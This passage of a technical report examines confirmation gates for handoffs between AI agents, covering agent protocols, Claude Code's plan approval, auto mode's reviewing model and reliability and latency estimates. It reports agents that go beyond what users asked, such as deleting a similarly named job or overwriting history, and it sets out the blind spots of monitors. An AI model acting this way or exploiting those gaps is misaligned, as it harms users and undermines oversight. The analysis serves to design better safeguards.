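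Stronger models gained less from ProvenanceGuard on the office tasks. GPT-5 missed 7.4% of the wrong actions with ProvenanceGuard, up from 2.3% with the single prompt, but it interrupted 13.2% of successful tasks, down from 45.2%. ProvenanceGuard made an average of 3.6 model calls per case. These cost an average of 1.1 cents across four commercial models, compared with 0.3 cents for the single prompt. Each case took 2.9 seconds with a fast commercial model and 7.5 seconds with a small model on the researchers' own hardware.

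ProvenanceGuard can't check text that the agent is supposed to write itself, such as the body of an email, because the wording has no source to trace. It also doesn't check whether the agent's plan is correct, so an action can fit the plan and still be wrong if the agent misread the request. In a system with a gate, the approved restatement could replace that plan.

Tracing values to their sources may also miss an omitted exception. If the archiving worker fails to exclude disputed accounts, every account number it proposes still comes from the list of inactive accounts, so each value has a valid source.

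## What existing protocols and products actually confirm

An orchestrator that hands over the archiving job might confirm five things: that the handoff arrived, that it reached an agent with the right identity and skills, that the agent is willing to do the job, that the agent understands it, and that the agent has permission to do it. Existing agent messaging protocols cover most of these. The main gap is understanding, because the protocols usually rely on the receiver to notice a problem and ask.

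### Agreeing to a request

Standards for messages between software agents are older than language models. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), an international standards body, wrote some for agents that communicated in formal languages. In its request protocol (FIPA, 2002), one agent asks another to do something, and the receiver agrees or refuses. If it agrees, it later reports success or failure. It can skip the agreement message when none is needed, for instance because the job is very quick.

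In the accompanying library of message types, FIPA (2002) defines an "agree" message that repeats the requested action and adds any conditions. In one example, an agent asks another to deliver a box to a location. The second agent replies with the same box number and coordinates, and adds that the order has low priority. Because the reply only repeats the coordinates, it would look the same if the two agents measured them from different starting points. The standard also doesn't require the requesting agent to compare the reply with its request.

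One of the conditions can be a further message from the sender, which FIPA suggests a manager can use to make a contractor wait until the manager is ready. Developers in 2002 therefore had most of the parts of a gate, including a repeated instruction, a hold and a release. But FIPA intended the hold for timing and did not include the check.

A receiver can also reply "not-understood" at any point to tell the sender that it has done nothing in response to the message. This is the only message type in the library that every FIPA agent has to support. It suits a receiver that can't process a message, for instance because it doesn't recognise the vocabulary. A receiver that has misread a message without noticing will send "agree" instead.

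FIPA's contract-net protocol adds a review before the work starts. A manager describes a task and sets a deadline, and other agents refuse or send proposals with conditions such as a price or a completion time. The manager accepts or rejects each proposal, and the agents it accepts must do the work. A strange proposal could reveal a misunderstanding, but the manager is mainly looking for the best offer. A worker that has overlooked the exception for disputes has less to check, so it might offer to finish sooner and win the job.

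### Task states in A2A

Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, is a protocol for agents built by different companies. Each agent publishes an "Agent Card" that lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. An early version of the specification requires the receiving server to authenticate every request. The sender can therefore find an agent that advertises the right skill, and the receiver can check who sent the request.

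A2A then tracks the task through a series of states. According to Google Cloud's *REST Resource*, a reference for developers, "submitted" means the task has arrived and the receiver has acknowledged it. "Working" means the agent is processing the task, and "completed" means the agent has finished it. An agent that decides not to do the task can mark it "rejected", which covers willingness. "Auth-required" covers some questions of permission by pausing the task until the agent gets credentials for another system.

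The state that comes closest to confirming understanding is "input-required", which pauses the task until the agent gets more information. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 18 protocols, illustrates it with the request "Book a flight to Springfield". The receiving agent can ask whether the user means Illinois or Massachusetts before it books anything. But the task pauses only if the agent notices that there are two Springfields. If it assumes Illinois, the task goes from "submitted" to "working" to "completed" with no sign that the request was ambiguous.

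A developer could build a gate from these parts. The worker would put its restatement in a status message, switch the task to "input-required" and wait for the sender's approval. A2A allows this but doesn't require it.

The protocol has a safeguard against incompatible connection methods but none against differences in meaning, such as two agents interpreting "inactive" differently. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, a client uses the first connection method on the Agent Card that it supports, and fails closed if it supports none.

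### Proposals for agreeing on meaning

Two proposals from late 2025 would go further. Li, Liu and Yuen (2025), in *LLM Agent Communication Protocol (LACP) Requires Urgent Standardization*, propose that agents label each message PLAN, ACT or OBSERVE. A PLAN states an intention, an ACT calls a tool, and an OBSERVE returns a result. Agents would also sign their messages and could group actions into transactions, which take effect completely or not at all.

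LACP's "semantic layer" consists mainly of these labels. A PLAN must include text in ordinary language, but the protocol doesn't check how the receiver interprets it. Labelling the archiving handoff a PLAN, or signing it, wouldn't settle what "inactive" means. Signing had the same limit in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Li and colleagues also built a small prototype in which an agent used a calculator on another server.

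*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (Fleming, Muscariello and colleagues, 2025) goes further by having two agents agree on a shared schema before any work starts. The schema is a machine-readable list of the tasks, terms and required details in a field such as travel. The software then tries to match each part of a request to the schema. If a user wants to fly to "New York", the software asks which airport instead of guessing, because the schema requires an airport code and the city has several airports.

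The researchers tested this on general-knowledge questions with several possible meanings and on flight bookings with an unresolved detail. They compared it with two other agents, one that had to guess and one that could ask questions in its own words. The table shows accuracy on the ambiguous items.

| Test | Model | Guessing | Free questions | Shared schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Claude Sonnet | 35% | 44% | 52% |
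| General knowledge | Gemma | 25% | 28% | 38% |
| Flight bookings | Claude Sonnet | 0% | 67% | 72% |
| Flight bookings | Gemma | 16% | 75% | 88% |

The paper's headline gain is 13 to 72 percentage points over guessing, but only 5 to 13 points over free questions, though the schema also used fewer model calls on the bookings. These figures come from single runs without significance tests, and a simulated user answered every question correctly.

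Fleming and colleagues also tested the procedure without the schema's list of possible values. On a sample of the general-knowledge questions, Sonnet's accuracy fell from 51% to 35%, close to the 33% it got by guessing. On flight bookings it stayed at 72%. A model can detect without help that the airline is missing, but it may miss a question's second meaning. For the archiving job, a schema that listed both "no logins" and "no purchases" under "inactive" could prompt a question that the worker wouldn't otherwise ask, but whoever wrote the schema would have to anticipate both meanings.

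Even then, the schema confirms only that a request is complete and uses agreed terms. If "exceptions" is an optional field, the worker can leave it empty and the result still fits the schema.

### How much of this is in use

The next table shows what each design offers for the five things an orchestrator might want to confirm.

| Design | Arrival | Identity or skill | Willingness | Understanding | Permission |
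|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FIPA request | Any reply | Not covered | Agree or refuse | An echo, or "not-understood" | Not covered |
| FIPA contract net | Any reply | Not covered | A binding proposal | The proposal may reveal a mistake | The manager's acceptance only |
| A2A | "Submitted" | Agent Card and credentials | "Rejected" if unwilling | A question, if the agent has doubts | Credentials |
| LACP | Status reports | Signatures | Not covered | Message labels only | Not covered |
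| Layered architecture | Left to existing networks | Not covered | Agree or refuse | Shared terms, and questions about unclear values | Not covered |

Reviews of the field suggest that confirming understanding is the least developed part of other protocols too. Yuan and colleagues gave 13 of the 18 protocols they reviewed full marks for transporting messages, but only three (A2A, Agora and PXP) full marks for clarification. They scored the protocols mainly from their specifications, so the marks reflect what a protocol provides for rather than how well agents use it.

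The mark for A2A also looks generous. Yuan and colleagues write elsewhere in the survey that A2A doesn't specify how agents negotiate meaning when a request is ambiguous. The mark is consistent with this if full marks require only a way to ask for clarification.

Fleming and colleagues seem to go too far in claiming that no current protocol lets agents find, negotiate and fix a shared context. Agora does something similar. Its agents can discuss a new kind of task in ordinary language and write down what they agree on in a "Protocol Document", which they reuse for later requests. If the document stops working, they return to ordinary language and revise it. Sander, Gidey and colleagues (2026), in *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols*, examined nine actively maintained protocols with evidence of adoption, including Agora, and found two that negotiate message schemas while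 running.

Agents can therefore negotiate more than proposals, but this negotiation covers the general form and meaning of messages. Two agents could agree on a perfect document for archiving jobs, and one could still misread the next handoff. A2A's states are closer to practical use, since Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* documents them as part of a product. No protocol described here makes the receiver restate each instruction and wait for somebody to compare the restatement with the original.

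### Plan approval in Claude Code

A product can add a check that its protocol lacks. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an experimental feature called agent teams, in which a lead agent gives tasks to other agents, called teammates. For risky work, a teammate can first write a plan, which is a kind of restatement.

*Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, February 2026) described something close to a gate. A teammate agent could read files but not change them until the lead agent approved its plan. If the lead rejected the plan, the teammate revised and resubmitted it. Users could also give the lead criteria, such as rejecting any plan that would change the structure of the database.

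By October, the procedure had changed. According to Anthropic's documentation, *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, a teammate still works in read-only mode until its plan is ready and still asks the lead for approval, but Claude Code now approves the plan as soon as the request arrives, "without the lead reviewing it". The documentation doesn't explain why.

The teammate still has to plan before it changes anything, which may help it think the job through. But the approval is no longer evidence that the plan is right. A plan for the archiving job that left out the exception for disputes would get the same approval as one that included it. Someone who saw only the plan, request and approval messages could easily mistake this for a working gate.

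Claude Code acknowledges delivery by reporting a message as sent once it has written the message to the recipient's mailbox file. It also informs the recipient that the message came from another agent, not from the user. A teammate can't consent on the user's behalf or get around the user's refusal of an action by passing that action to another teammate.

After the plan is approved, edits and commands still go through the usual permission prompts unless the user has chosen a mode that skips them. The prompts appear in the lead's session for the user to answer. They could stop some mistakes that a plan review would have caught, but each prompt shows only one action. For example, a request to run a script called `archive_inactive.py` looks the same whether or not the script excludes disputed accounts.

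### Approving out of habit

Permission prompts also depend on people reading them. Anthropic reports in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) that users approve 97% of them. It takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex, although it grants that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

The second point could explain the whole figure. If 97% of requests are harmless, a user who reads every one carefully will approve 97%, but a user who reads none will also approve nearly all. Telling them apart requires knowing what users do when a request is dangerous.

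Anthropic tested this with 1,053 paid testers, who knew the study was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. These results are much better evidence of habitual approval than the approval rate is, and the decline is consistent with people paying less attention over time.

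Ordinary users may do better than the testers, who weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose from a bad command. Anthropic also published the study to support a change to its product. Still, users would have to catch bad commands several times as often as the testers did to catch even half of them.

Users' settings also suggest that many are tired of the prompts. According to Anthropic, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or chosen "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Some may have sensibly decided that their work was low-risk, but the choice also removes the prompt from later, riskier commands.

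Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This suggests that people engage more with an account of the whole job than with a series of commands, which favours asking a person to check one restatement instead of dozens of actions. Not every rejection points to a misunderstanding, because a user may reject a plan to add an idea or choose another approach. In agent teams, however, Claude Code approves the teammates' plans automatically.

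### What replaced the prompts

In August, Anthropic began making "auto mode" the default for Claude Code users on its individual and team plans, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. In this mode, a separate model, rather than the user, reviews actions that could do harm and lets safe ones proceed. If the model blocks an action, Claude tries another approach or asks the user. After repeated blocks, the software returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

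Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study with paid testers. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker evidence because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work.

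The reviewing model mainly checks permission, but it also catches some misunderstandings. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Anthropic's earlier account of the system, describes a user who asks an agent to "cancel my job". The agent finds the job with the most similar name and tries to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block the deletion because the user may have meant a different job. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision.

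The system also checks handoffs. A subagent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so anything the orchestrator adds could look authorised. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the reviewing model therefore compares it with the user's request and can block the delegation. This check could catch a wrong handoff, but it can't reveal a misreading by the subagent, because it happens before the subagent has said how it understands the task.

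In Anthropic's early tests, the full system blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

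In the design Anthropic described, the reviewing model doesn't receive the results of the agent's earlier steps, because they might contain text meant to manipulate it. In the archiving job, it would receive the user's instruction to leave out disputed accounts and the command to archive account 4,012. But if the only evidence of the dispute was in a database result, the model couldn't detect that the command violated the instruction.

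## Effects on reliability, latency and cost

Misunderstandings and gate delays both add up over the many handoffs a large job can involve. Simple formulas give rough estimates of both, though some of the inputs have to be guesses.

### Reliability over several handoffs

Without a gate, a handoff succeeds if the worker understands it, which has a chance of 1 − m if the worker misunderstands a share m of its instructions. With a gate, a handoff can succeed in two ways. Either the worker understands the instruction and no false alarm spoils the job, or the worker misunderstands it, the checker notices and the repair works. Adding the two gives:

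chance of success = (1 − m)(1 − a(1 − s)) + m × d × r

Here a is the false-alarm rate, s is the share of false alarms that end well, d is the catch rate and r is the chance that a repair works. A chain of n handoffs succeeds only if every handoff does, so its chance of success is the chance that a single handoff succeeds, raised to the power n. The formula excludes cases where a worker understands an instruction but carries it out badly, so real jobs will succeed less often.

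Suppose, as in the break-even example, that workers misunderstand 5% of instructions, the checker catches 70% of the misunderstandings and repair corrects 80% of those caught. Suppose also that the checker wrongly flags 5% of correct restatements and that the handoff still succeeds after 98% of these false alarms. A gate then raises the success rate of one handoff from 95% to 97.7%. Over six handoffs, success rises from about 74% to 87%.

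These inputs are illustrative. The next table changes one or two at a time, using measurements from related systems where possible.

| Inputs | Success over six handoffs |
|---|---|
| No gates | 74% |
| Gates, with the inputs above | 87% |
| Catch rate of 37%, as for omissions with the best single prompt in Fox and colleagues' medical notes | 80% |
| Catch rate of 79%, as for the program in Chen and colleagues' system | 89% |
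| Repair success of 50%, as for the hardest type of error in AgentAsk | 81% |
| False-alarm rate of 20%, of which 90% end well | 78% |
| False-alarm rate of 43%, of which 90% end well | 68% |

The last row is plausible, because the model-based checker that Chen and colleagues compared with their program had a false-alarm rate of at least 43% on a small sample of decisions. At that rate, a chain with gates would be less reliable than one without them, though stronger models should do better.

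A gate improves reliability only if it repairs more misunderstandings than it spoils correct handoffs. With the original catch and repair rates, it can spoil up to 2.9% of correct handoffs without lowering reliability when workers misunderstand 5% of instructions, but only 0.6% when they misunderstand 1%. Better workers therefore need a more precise checker. If workers misunderstand 1% of instructions, a checker with a 20% false-alarm rate lowers success over six handoffs from 94% to 86%, even if 90% of the false alarms end well.

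*Look Before You Leap* (2026), a paper on checking agents' actions before they run, treats wrongly refused actions as recoverable because the agent learns of the refusal and can try again. It therefore recommends setting a limit on silent failures, then choosing the strictness that lets through the most correct actions within that limit. This makes sense only if agents recover well, and Chen and colleagues' merger often failed to recover.

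Repair greatly affects how many jobs finish correctly. If the gate in the example only blocked flagged jobs and never tried to repair them, 54% of six-handoff jobs would finish correctly, against 74% without gates. About 7% would go ahead on a misunderstanding, against 26% without gates. The other 39% would stop safely, which could be worth accepting to prevent mistaken deletions, but not to prevent errors in counting accounts.

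Designers can also improve reliability by removing handoffs. Three handoffs without gates all succeed about 86% of the time, nearly as often as six with gates. Giving two related steps to one agent removes the risk of a misread handoff between them, though the agent may have a longer context to keep track of.

### When errors aren't independent

The chain formula assumes that errors are independent, which isn't true when agents share misreadings. Within a gate, shared misreadings lower the catch rate. A researcher who plants random errors in restatements might find that a checker catches 70% of them, but the checker is more likely to share real misreadings. If it shared half of the worker's misreadings and caught 70% of the rest, the catch rate would fall to 35%, and success over six handoffs would drop from 87% to 80%.

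Gates can slightly lower the success rate when misreadings are concentrated in the same jobs. Suppose 5% of requests are so vague that workers misread all six handoffs, while workers understand every handoff from the other 95%. The average misunderstanding rate is still 5%, but now 95% of jobs succeed without any gates. If each handoff has its own gate and corrections don't carry over from one to the next, success falls to 94.6%, because a vague job needs six successful repairs in a row, which almost never happens, and false alarms spoil a few of the good jobs.

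A single gate at the start would do much better, with 97.7% success, if its correction carried over to all later handoffs. Real jobs presumably fall between these extremes, with some misunderstandings coming from the request and others arising along the way. The more that come from the request, the stronger the case for concentrating effort on the gate at the start.

The formula also assumes that one misunderstanding ruins the job, but a later agent may fix it. In *Sherlock*, Ro, Qiu and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption by damaging single steps in more than 100 workflows. They changed a step's instructions, removed some of its context or replaced its output, then reran the later steps and compared the final answers.

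Damage to the last step did the most harm, because no later step could correct it. Damage to the first step did the second most, since an early misreading could spread through the whole workflow. Damage to the middle steps did the least. If a designer can add only two checks, the request and the final action are sensible places for them.

Steps that combined several inputs were also more vulnerable, but the number of steps that depended on a given step made little difference. Ro and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer, not the wasted work. A gate before an orchestrator splits a job among ten workers may still be worthwhile, because ten workers doing the wrong job waste ten times as much effort as one.

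### How errors spread in different teams

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google and MIT, 2025) contains the best-known measurements of how errors spread. It compares a single agent with four kinds of team on six benchmarks, using nine models and the same total computing budget for each arrangement.

In an independent team, agents work alone and the system joins their answers without comparing them. In a centralized team, an orchestrator directs the workers and checks their results. In a decentralized team, agents debate with one another. A hybrid team has an orchestrator, but workers can also send some messages directly to each other.

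| Arrangement | Average success | Extra turns compared with one agent | "Error amplification" | Context omissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | – | 1.0 | 15.8–25.2% |
| Independent | 37.0% | 58% | 17.2 | 24.1% |
| Decentralized | 47.7% | 263% | 7.8 | 11.2% |
| Centralized | 46.3% | 285% | 4.4 | 8.3% |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 515% | 5.1 | – |

The amplification figures are estimates, from the text in the agents' traces, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failure rates. A single agent already fails 53% of the time, so no team could fail even twice as often, let alone the 17 times that the figure for independent teams might suggest. When Kim and colleagues compared failure rates directly, teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as one agent. The averages in the table imply that centralized teams failed about as often as a single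 agent.

Amplification also had no significant effect on success once Kim and colleagues accounted for other factors, such as efficiency. But they had estimated only one amplification value for each arrangement and used it for all the benchmarks, which left very little variation to learn from.

*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) uses assumptions close to those of the chain formula to derive a limit on true error amplification. If errors are independent and any surviving error ruins the result, a team of n agents can fail at most n times as often as one agent. By the same reasoning, a hub that catches a share d of the errors lowers the limit to n(1 − d).

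The paper compares this with Kim and colleagues' figures of 17.2 and 4.4, which have a ratio of 3.9. Those figures measure extra work, so they can't be used to estimate a gate's catch rate. If they were failure rates, they would imply that an orchestrator catches about 74% of errors, close to the 70% assumed above.

Context omissions, in which an agent fails to use something established earlier, are more relevant. The archiving worker made one when it didn't apply the exception for disputes. These omissions were least common in centralized teams, which suggests that review by an orchestrator helps. But the orchestrator reviewed finished work rather than restatements, and centralized teams differ from independent ones in many other ways. Even with fewer omissions, centralized teams were no more successful than a single agent.

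Whether a team helped depended mostly on the task. Centralized teams scored 81% higher than a single agent on financial analysis, where agents could research filings, news and operations separately. They scored 50% lower on a planning task in Minecraft, where one agent could look up a recipe, move the materials and craft the item in three turns, but a team might split those steps among three agents. Gates would make the handoffs between those agents safer, but most of the handoffs were unnecessary.

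#### Errors that reach the hub

A hub can also spread errors. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models errors as spreading through a team of agents much like an infection. The fitted rate of spread was 0.67 for centralized teams and 0.37 for decentralized ones. Given enough time, the error reached 100% of the system in centralized teams and 98% in decentralized ones, so the main difference was speed.

This is consistent with the lower omission rate in centralized teams. An orchestrator can stop a worker's error before it reaches other agents, but it passes any error it accepts or makes itself on to every worker. This is another reason to put a gate on the instruction the orchestrator receives.

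### How delays add up

A gate delays a handoff by the time it takes to write the restatement and check it, plus the time for any repair. In a sequence, these delays add up:

total time = sum over all steps of (work + restatement + check + chance of a flag × time to resolve it)

A 7-second gate adds 12% to the duration of a 60-second step but 140% to that of a 5-second one. The small models in *GenCoord* took about seven seconds to reach a commitment in ordinary conversation. That duration is also plausible for two short model calls, since Ro and colleagues put a typical call at 2 to 3 seconds on their hardware. Larger models that reason at length could take much longer.

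When workers run in parallel, the job takes only as long as its slowest branch, so gate delays on different branches don't add up. With a 7-second gate on each, six 60-second steps take 402 seconds in sequence, 42 more than without gates. In parallel they take 67 seconds, only 7 more. If one worker needs 40 seconds and another needs 60, a 7-second gate on the shorter branch doesn't delay the result at all.

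Flags cause a larger relative delay when workers run in parallel than when they run in sequence. At the rates in the first example, the checker flags about 8% of restatements, including false alarms. With ten workers, the chance of at least one flag is 58%, and a single flag can delay the whole job. If each flag takes a minute to resolve, ten 60-second workers in parallel take about 102 seconds on average, 69% longer than without gates. The same ten steps in sequence take about 720 seconds, 20% longer than without gates. When nothing is flagged, gates add only 12% in either case.

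The checker can also become a bottleneck. Suppose a restatement takes 4 seconds to write and 3 to check. If ten workers restate their tasks at once and a single orchestrator checks them one by one, the last worker waits 34 seconds instead of 7. Using separate checkers avoids this queue, as does using a program that compares fixed fields almost instantly. If the checker is a person who is away from their desk, most of the delay is the wait for them to return.

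### Measured overheads

No measurement covers a complete restatement gate, but several studies report what similar steps add. The next table compares two of them. AgentAsk's baseline is the same multi-agent system without the controller that asks questions. The baseline for Chen and colleagues' system is a structured handoff without a checker, and the figures for that system average over runs with and without attacks.

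| Added step | Extra time | Extra tokens or money |
|---|---|---|
| AgentAsk with a small trained controller, school mathematics | 5–8% | 5–6% (money) |
| AgentAsk with GPT-5 as the controller, same test | 29% | 34% (money) |
| Model checker | 14% | 51% (tokens) |
| Requirement list with a program checker | 43% | 18% (tokens) |
| Signed requirement list with a program checker | 49% | 25% (tokens) |

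AgentAsk's overheads are low partly because it asks only when it detects a problem, whereas a gate requires a restatement every time. They were also measured in a favourable test. Lin and colleagues report overheads below 10% in their abstract, but in their detailed results the best small controller adds between 3% and 19% to the time taken, and more than 10% in five of the 15 combinations of framework and task.

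On a set of programming problems, AgentAsk's controller added 3% to the running time with the penalty for frequent questions and 18% without it. A checker that flags every small change of wording could waste time in the same way.

In Chen and colleagues' results, the program checker added fewer tokens than the model checker but more time. The program's check takes microseconds, so the delay probably comes from the orchestrator, which has to write out every requirement with an exact condition. When the researchers supplied a perfect signed list instead, model time fell from 15.9 seconds per run to 6.4. Models usually take longer to write text than to read it, so a gate that requires a long, detailed restatement may be slow even if checking it is instant.

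The 25% figure for signed lists is somewhat misleading because the system stopped early when an attacker altered a signed list, which saved tokens. Without attacks, signed lists used 51% more tokens than the baseline, about the same as the model checker.

Overhead also differs when measured per correct decision. With the small model Qwen3-8B and no attack, the model checker raised tokens per run by 52%, but fewer runs ended correctly, so each correct decision took 88% more tokens. With the unsigned list and the program, each correct decision took 12% more. These figures exclude the cost of decisions that broke a requirement, which could easily exceed the cost of the tokens. Both checkers greatly reduced the number of such decisions.

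#### Expensive checks

Some checks are far slower and more expensive. Ro and colleagues measured five common ways to verify a model's output, including having the model revise its own work, taking a majority vote over several answers, and debate between models. A single check multiplied the time by up to 28.9 and the cost by up to 53.2. Spending more didn't reliably improve accuracy, and some checks reduced it. A gate that compares two short texts should be much cheaper than a debate, but having models debate each restatement could add overheads of this size.

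The price of a check also depends on how much the checker reads. *The Cost of Saying Hello* uses a price of $3 per million tokens for a mid-tier model. At that price, reading a request, handoff and restatement that total 1,000 tokens costs 0.3 cents. If the sender does the checking with 100,000 tokens of its earlier work in context, reading costs 30 cents, unless the provider discounts recently processed text. A fresh checker that receives only the request, handoff and restatement is cheaper, but it can't use anything else in the sender's context.

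#### Connecting is cheap by comparison

*The Cost of Saying Hello* measured how long agents take to find out whether another agent or tool server has the right ability. On a simulated network where a message and its reply took 50 milliseconds, an A2A agent was ready to send its first task after 61 milliseconds. The older version of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, needed three exchanges and 230 milliseconds, while the newest version took 122 milliseconds.

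These connections test ability rather than understanding, but they show that network delay adds little to a gate's latency. One extra exchange on such a network takes about 1% of a 7-second gate, so designers who want faster gates should look at the models first.

Agents can also reuse what they have learned about each other. An A2A agent that had saved the other agent's Agent Card was ready in 2 milliseconds, without sending anything. A confirmed understanding is harder to reuse. The two agents could save the meaning of "inactive", but the worker still needs to restate the exceptions, which may be different for a new archiving job.

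A model that has to read a list of what the other side can do also uses up context. Each ability takes between 24 and 107 tokens, depending on the protocol. With 200 abilities, the longest list took up 11% of a 200,000-token context before the agent had read its task. Giving a worker only the tools it needs leaves more room for the handoff.

### Ways to cut the delay

The simplest way to save time is to skip the gate at handoffs where the break-even rule shows it isn't worthwhile. At the remaining handoffs, designers can check several restatements together. If a checker spends most of its 3 seconds starting up and reading the original request, checking ten restatements together may take much less than 30 seconds. But every worker then waits for the slowest restatement, and one false alarm can delay them all unless the checker gives a separate verdict on each restatement.

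A smaller checker can also help if it's well trained for the job. On the mathematics test, AgentAsk's 4-billion-parameter controller improved accuracy by 1.60 percentage points, compared with 1.84 for GPT-5, and added less than a third as much time. More than half of the small model's gain came from reinforcement learning, so replacing a strong checker with a cheaper one that hasn't been trained this way is risky. The savings could also disappear if the cheaper checker raises more false alarms.

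Using a program instead of a model for exact comparisons saves time without this risk, as long as the worker doesn't have to write much more to make them possible. The program could compare dates, amounts and account types, while a model judges differences in wording.

#### Starting work during the check

A worker can also start reversible work while the checker reads its restatement. In the archiving job, it could look up inactive accounts and prepare a list, but it wouldn't have access to the archiving tool until the release. If the checker flagged the restatement, the software would discard the list. Computer engineers call this speculative execution.

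Letting the worker start reversible work during the check saves at most the duration of the check or of that work, whichever is shorter. The worker still has to write its restatement first. If that takes 4 seconds, the check takes 3, and the step starts with at least 3 seconds of reading, a 60-second step takes 64 seconds instead of 67. A 5-second step takes 9 seconds instead of 12, so the gate adds 80% instead of 140%.

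*Sherlock* applies this idea to whole workflows. When a step finishes, the system starts the next steps while it checks the finished one. It runs ahead only as far as it can get in the time the check takes. If the check changes the result, the system discards the work that depended on the original result and reruns those steps. The table shows the average time this saved compared with waiting for each check.

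| Type of task | Less time until all steps finished | Less time until all checks finished |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 51.4% | 21.9% |
| Mathematics | 53.4% | 30.6% |
| Programming | 62.9% | 48.7% |

The last column is the one that matters for irreversible actions, because results are provisional until the checks finish. The gains were also uneven. At the 99th percentile of the mathematics runs (the slowest cases), the time until all checks finished fell by only 5.5%. These checks were much heavier than comparing two short texts, so a quick gate has less waiting time to hide.

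Working ahead wastes resources whenever the check fails. Ro and colleagues estimate the expected waste at each step as:

expected waste = (1 − match rate) × cost of the steps and checks run ahead

The match rate, which is how often the checked output agrees with the original, was commonly above 0.6 to 0.8 for instructions, programming and mathematics, but fell to between 0.10 and 0.13 for some checks on tasks that used tools. In the gate example, where the checker flags 8% of restatements, a worker that starts early wastes about a quarter of a second per handoff on average and saves almost three seconds. With a match rate of 0.10, nine in ten early starts would be wasted.

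One of *Sherlock*'s shortcuts would be dangerous in a gate. For instruction-following and tool tasks, the system keeps the work done ahead if the original and corrected outputs share enough wording. This comparison takes less than 0.05 seconds and was fairly good at telling whether two answers were equivalent. But a restatement that leaves out "except accounts with an open dispute" shares most of its words with the correct restatement, so the comparison could accept it. For programming and mathematics, the same kind of comparison did no better than chance, so *Sherlock* always redoes the work for those tasks.

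#### Keeping early work harmless

Other systems limit speculation to actions they can undo. In *TomasuLLM*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) had coding agents run predicted tool calls, such as a test suite, in isolated copies of their files. The system made the results permanent only after validating that step and every earlier one. This made agents 1.31 times as fast on 100 software repair tasks and 1.35 times as fast on 28 terminal tasks. The validation tested whether the predicted work was still valid, not whether the agent had understood its instructions, so these results show only that the isolation can work at useful speeds.

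*AOSpec* (2026) similarly excludes effects that the system can't isolate. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) is stricter and runs only read-only actions early, such as database lookups. Even read-only actions can cause harm. A worker that has misread whom a task concerns might send a private name to an outside search engine before the checker objects, and that search can't be undone.

Undoing the changes to files or records also leaves the misunderstanding in the worker's context, so it is safer to restart the worker from the point before its restatement, with the corrected handoff and none of the discarded work. For actions that nobody can undo, the worker can prepare everything except the last step. For example, it can draft an email to customers while the checker reads its restatement, but the software should block sending until the release.
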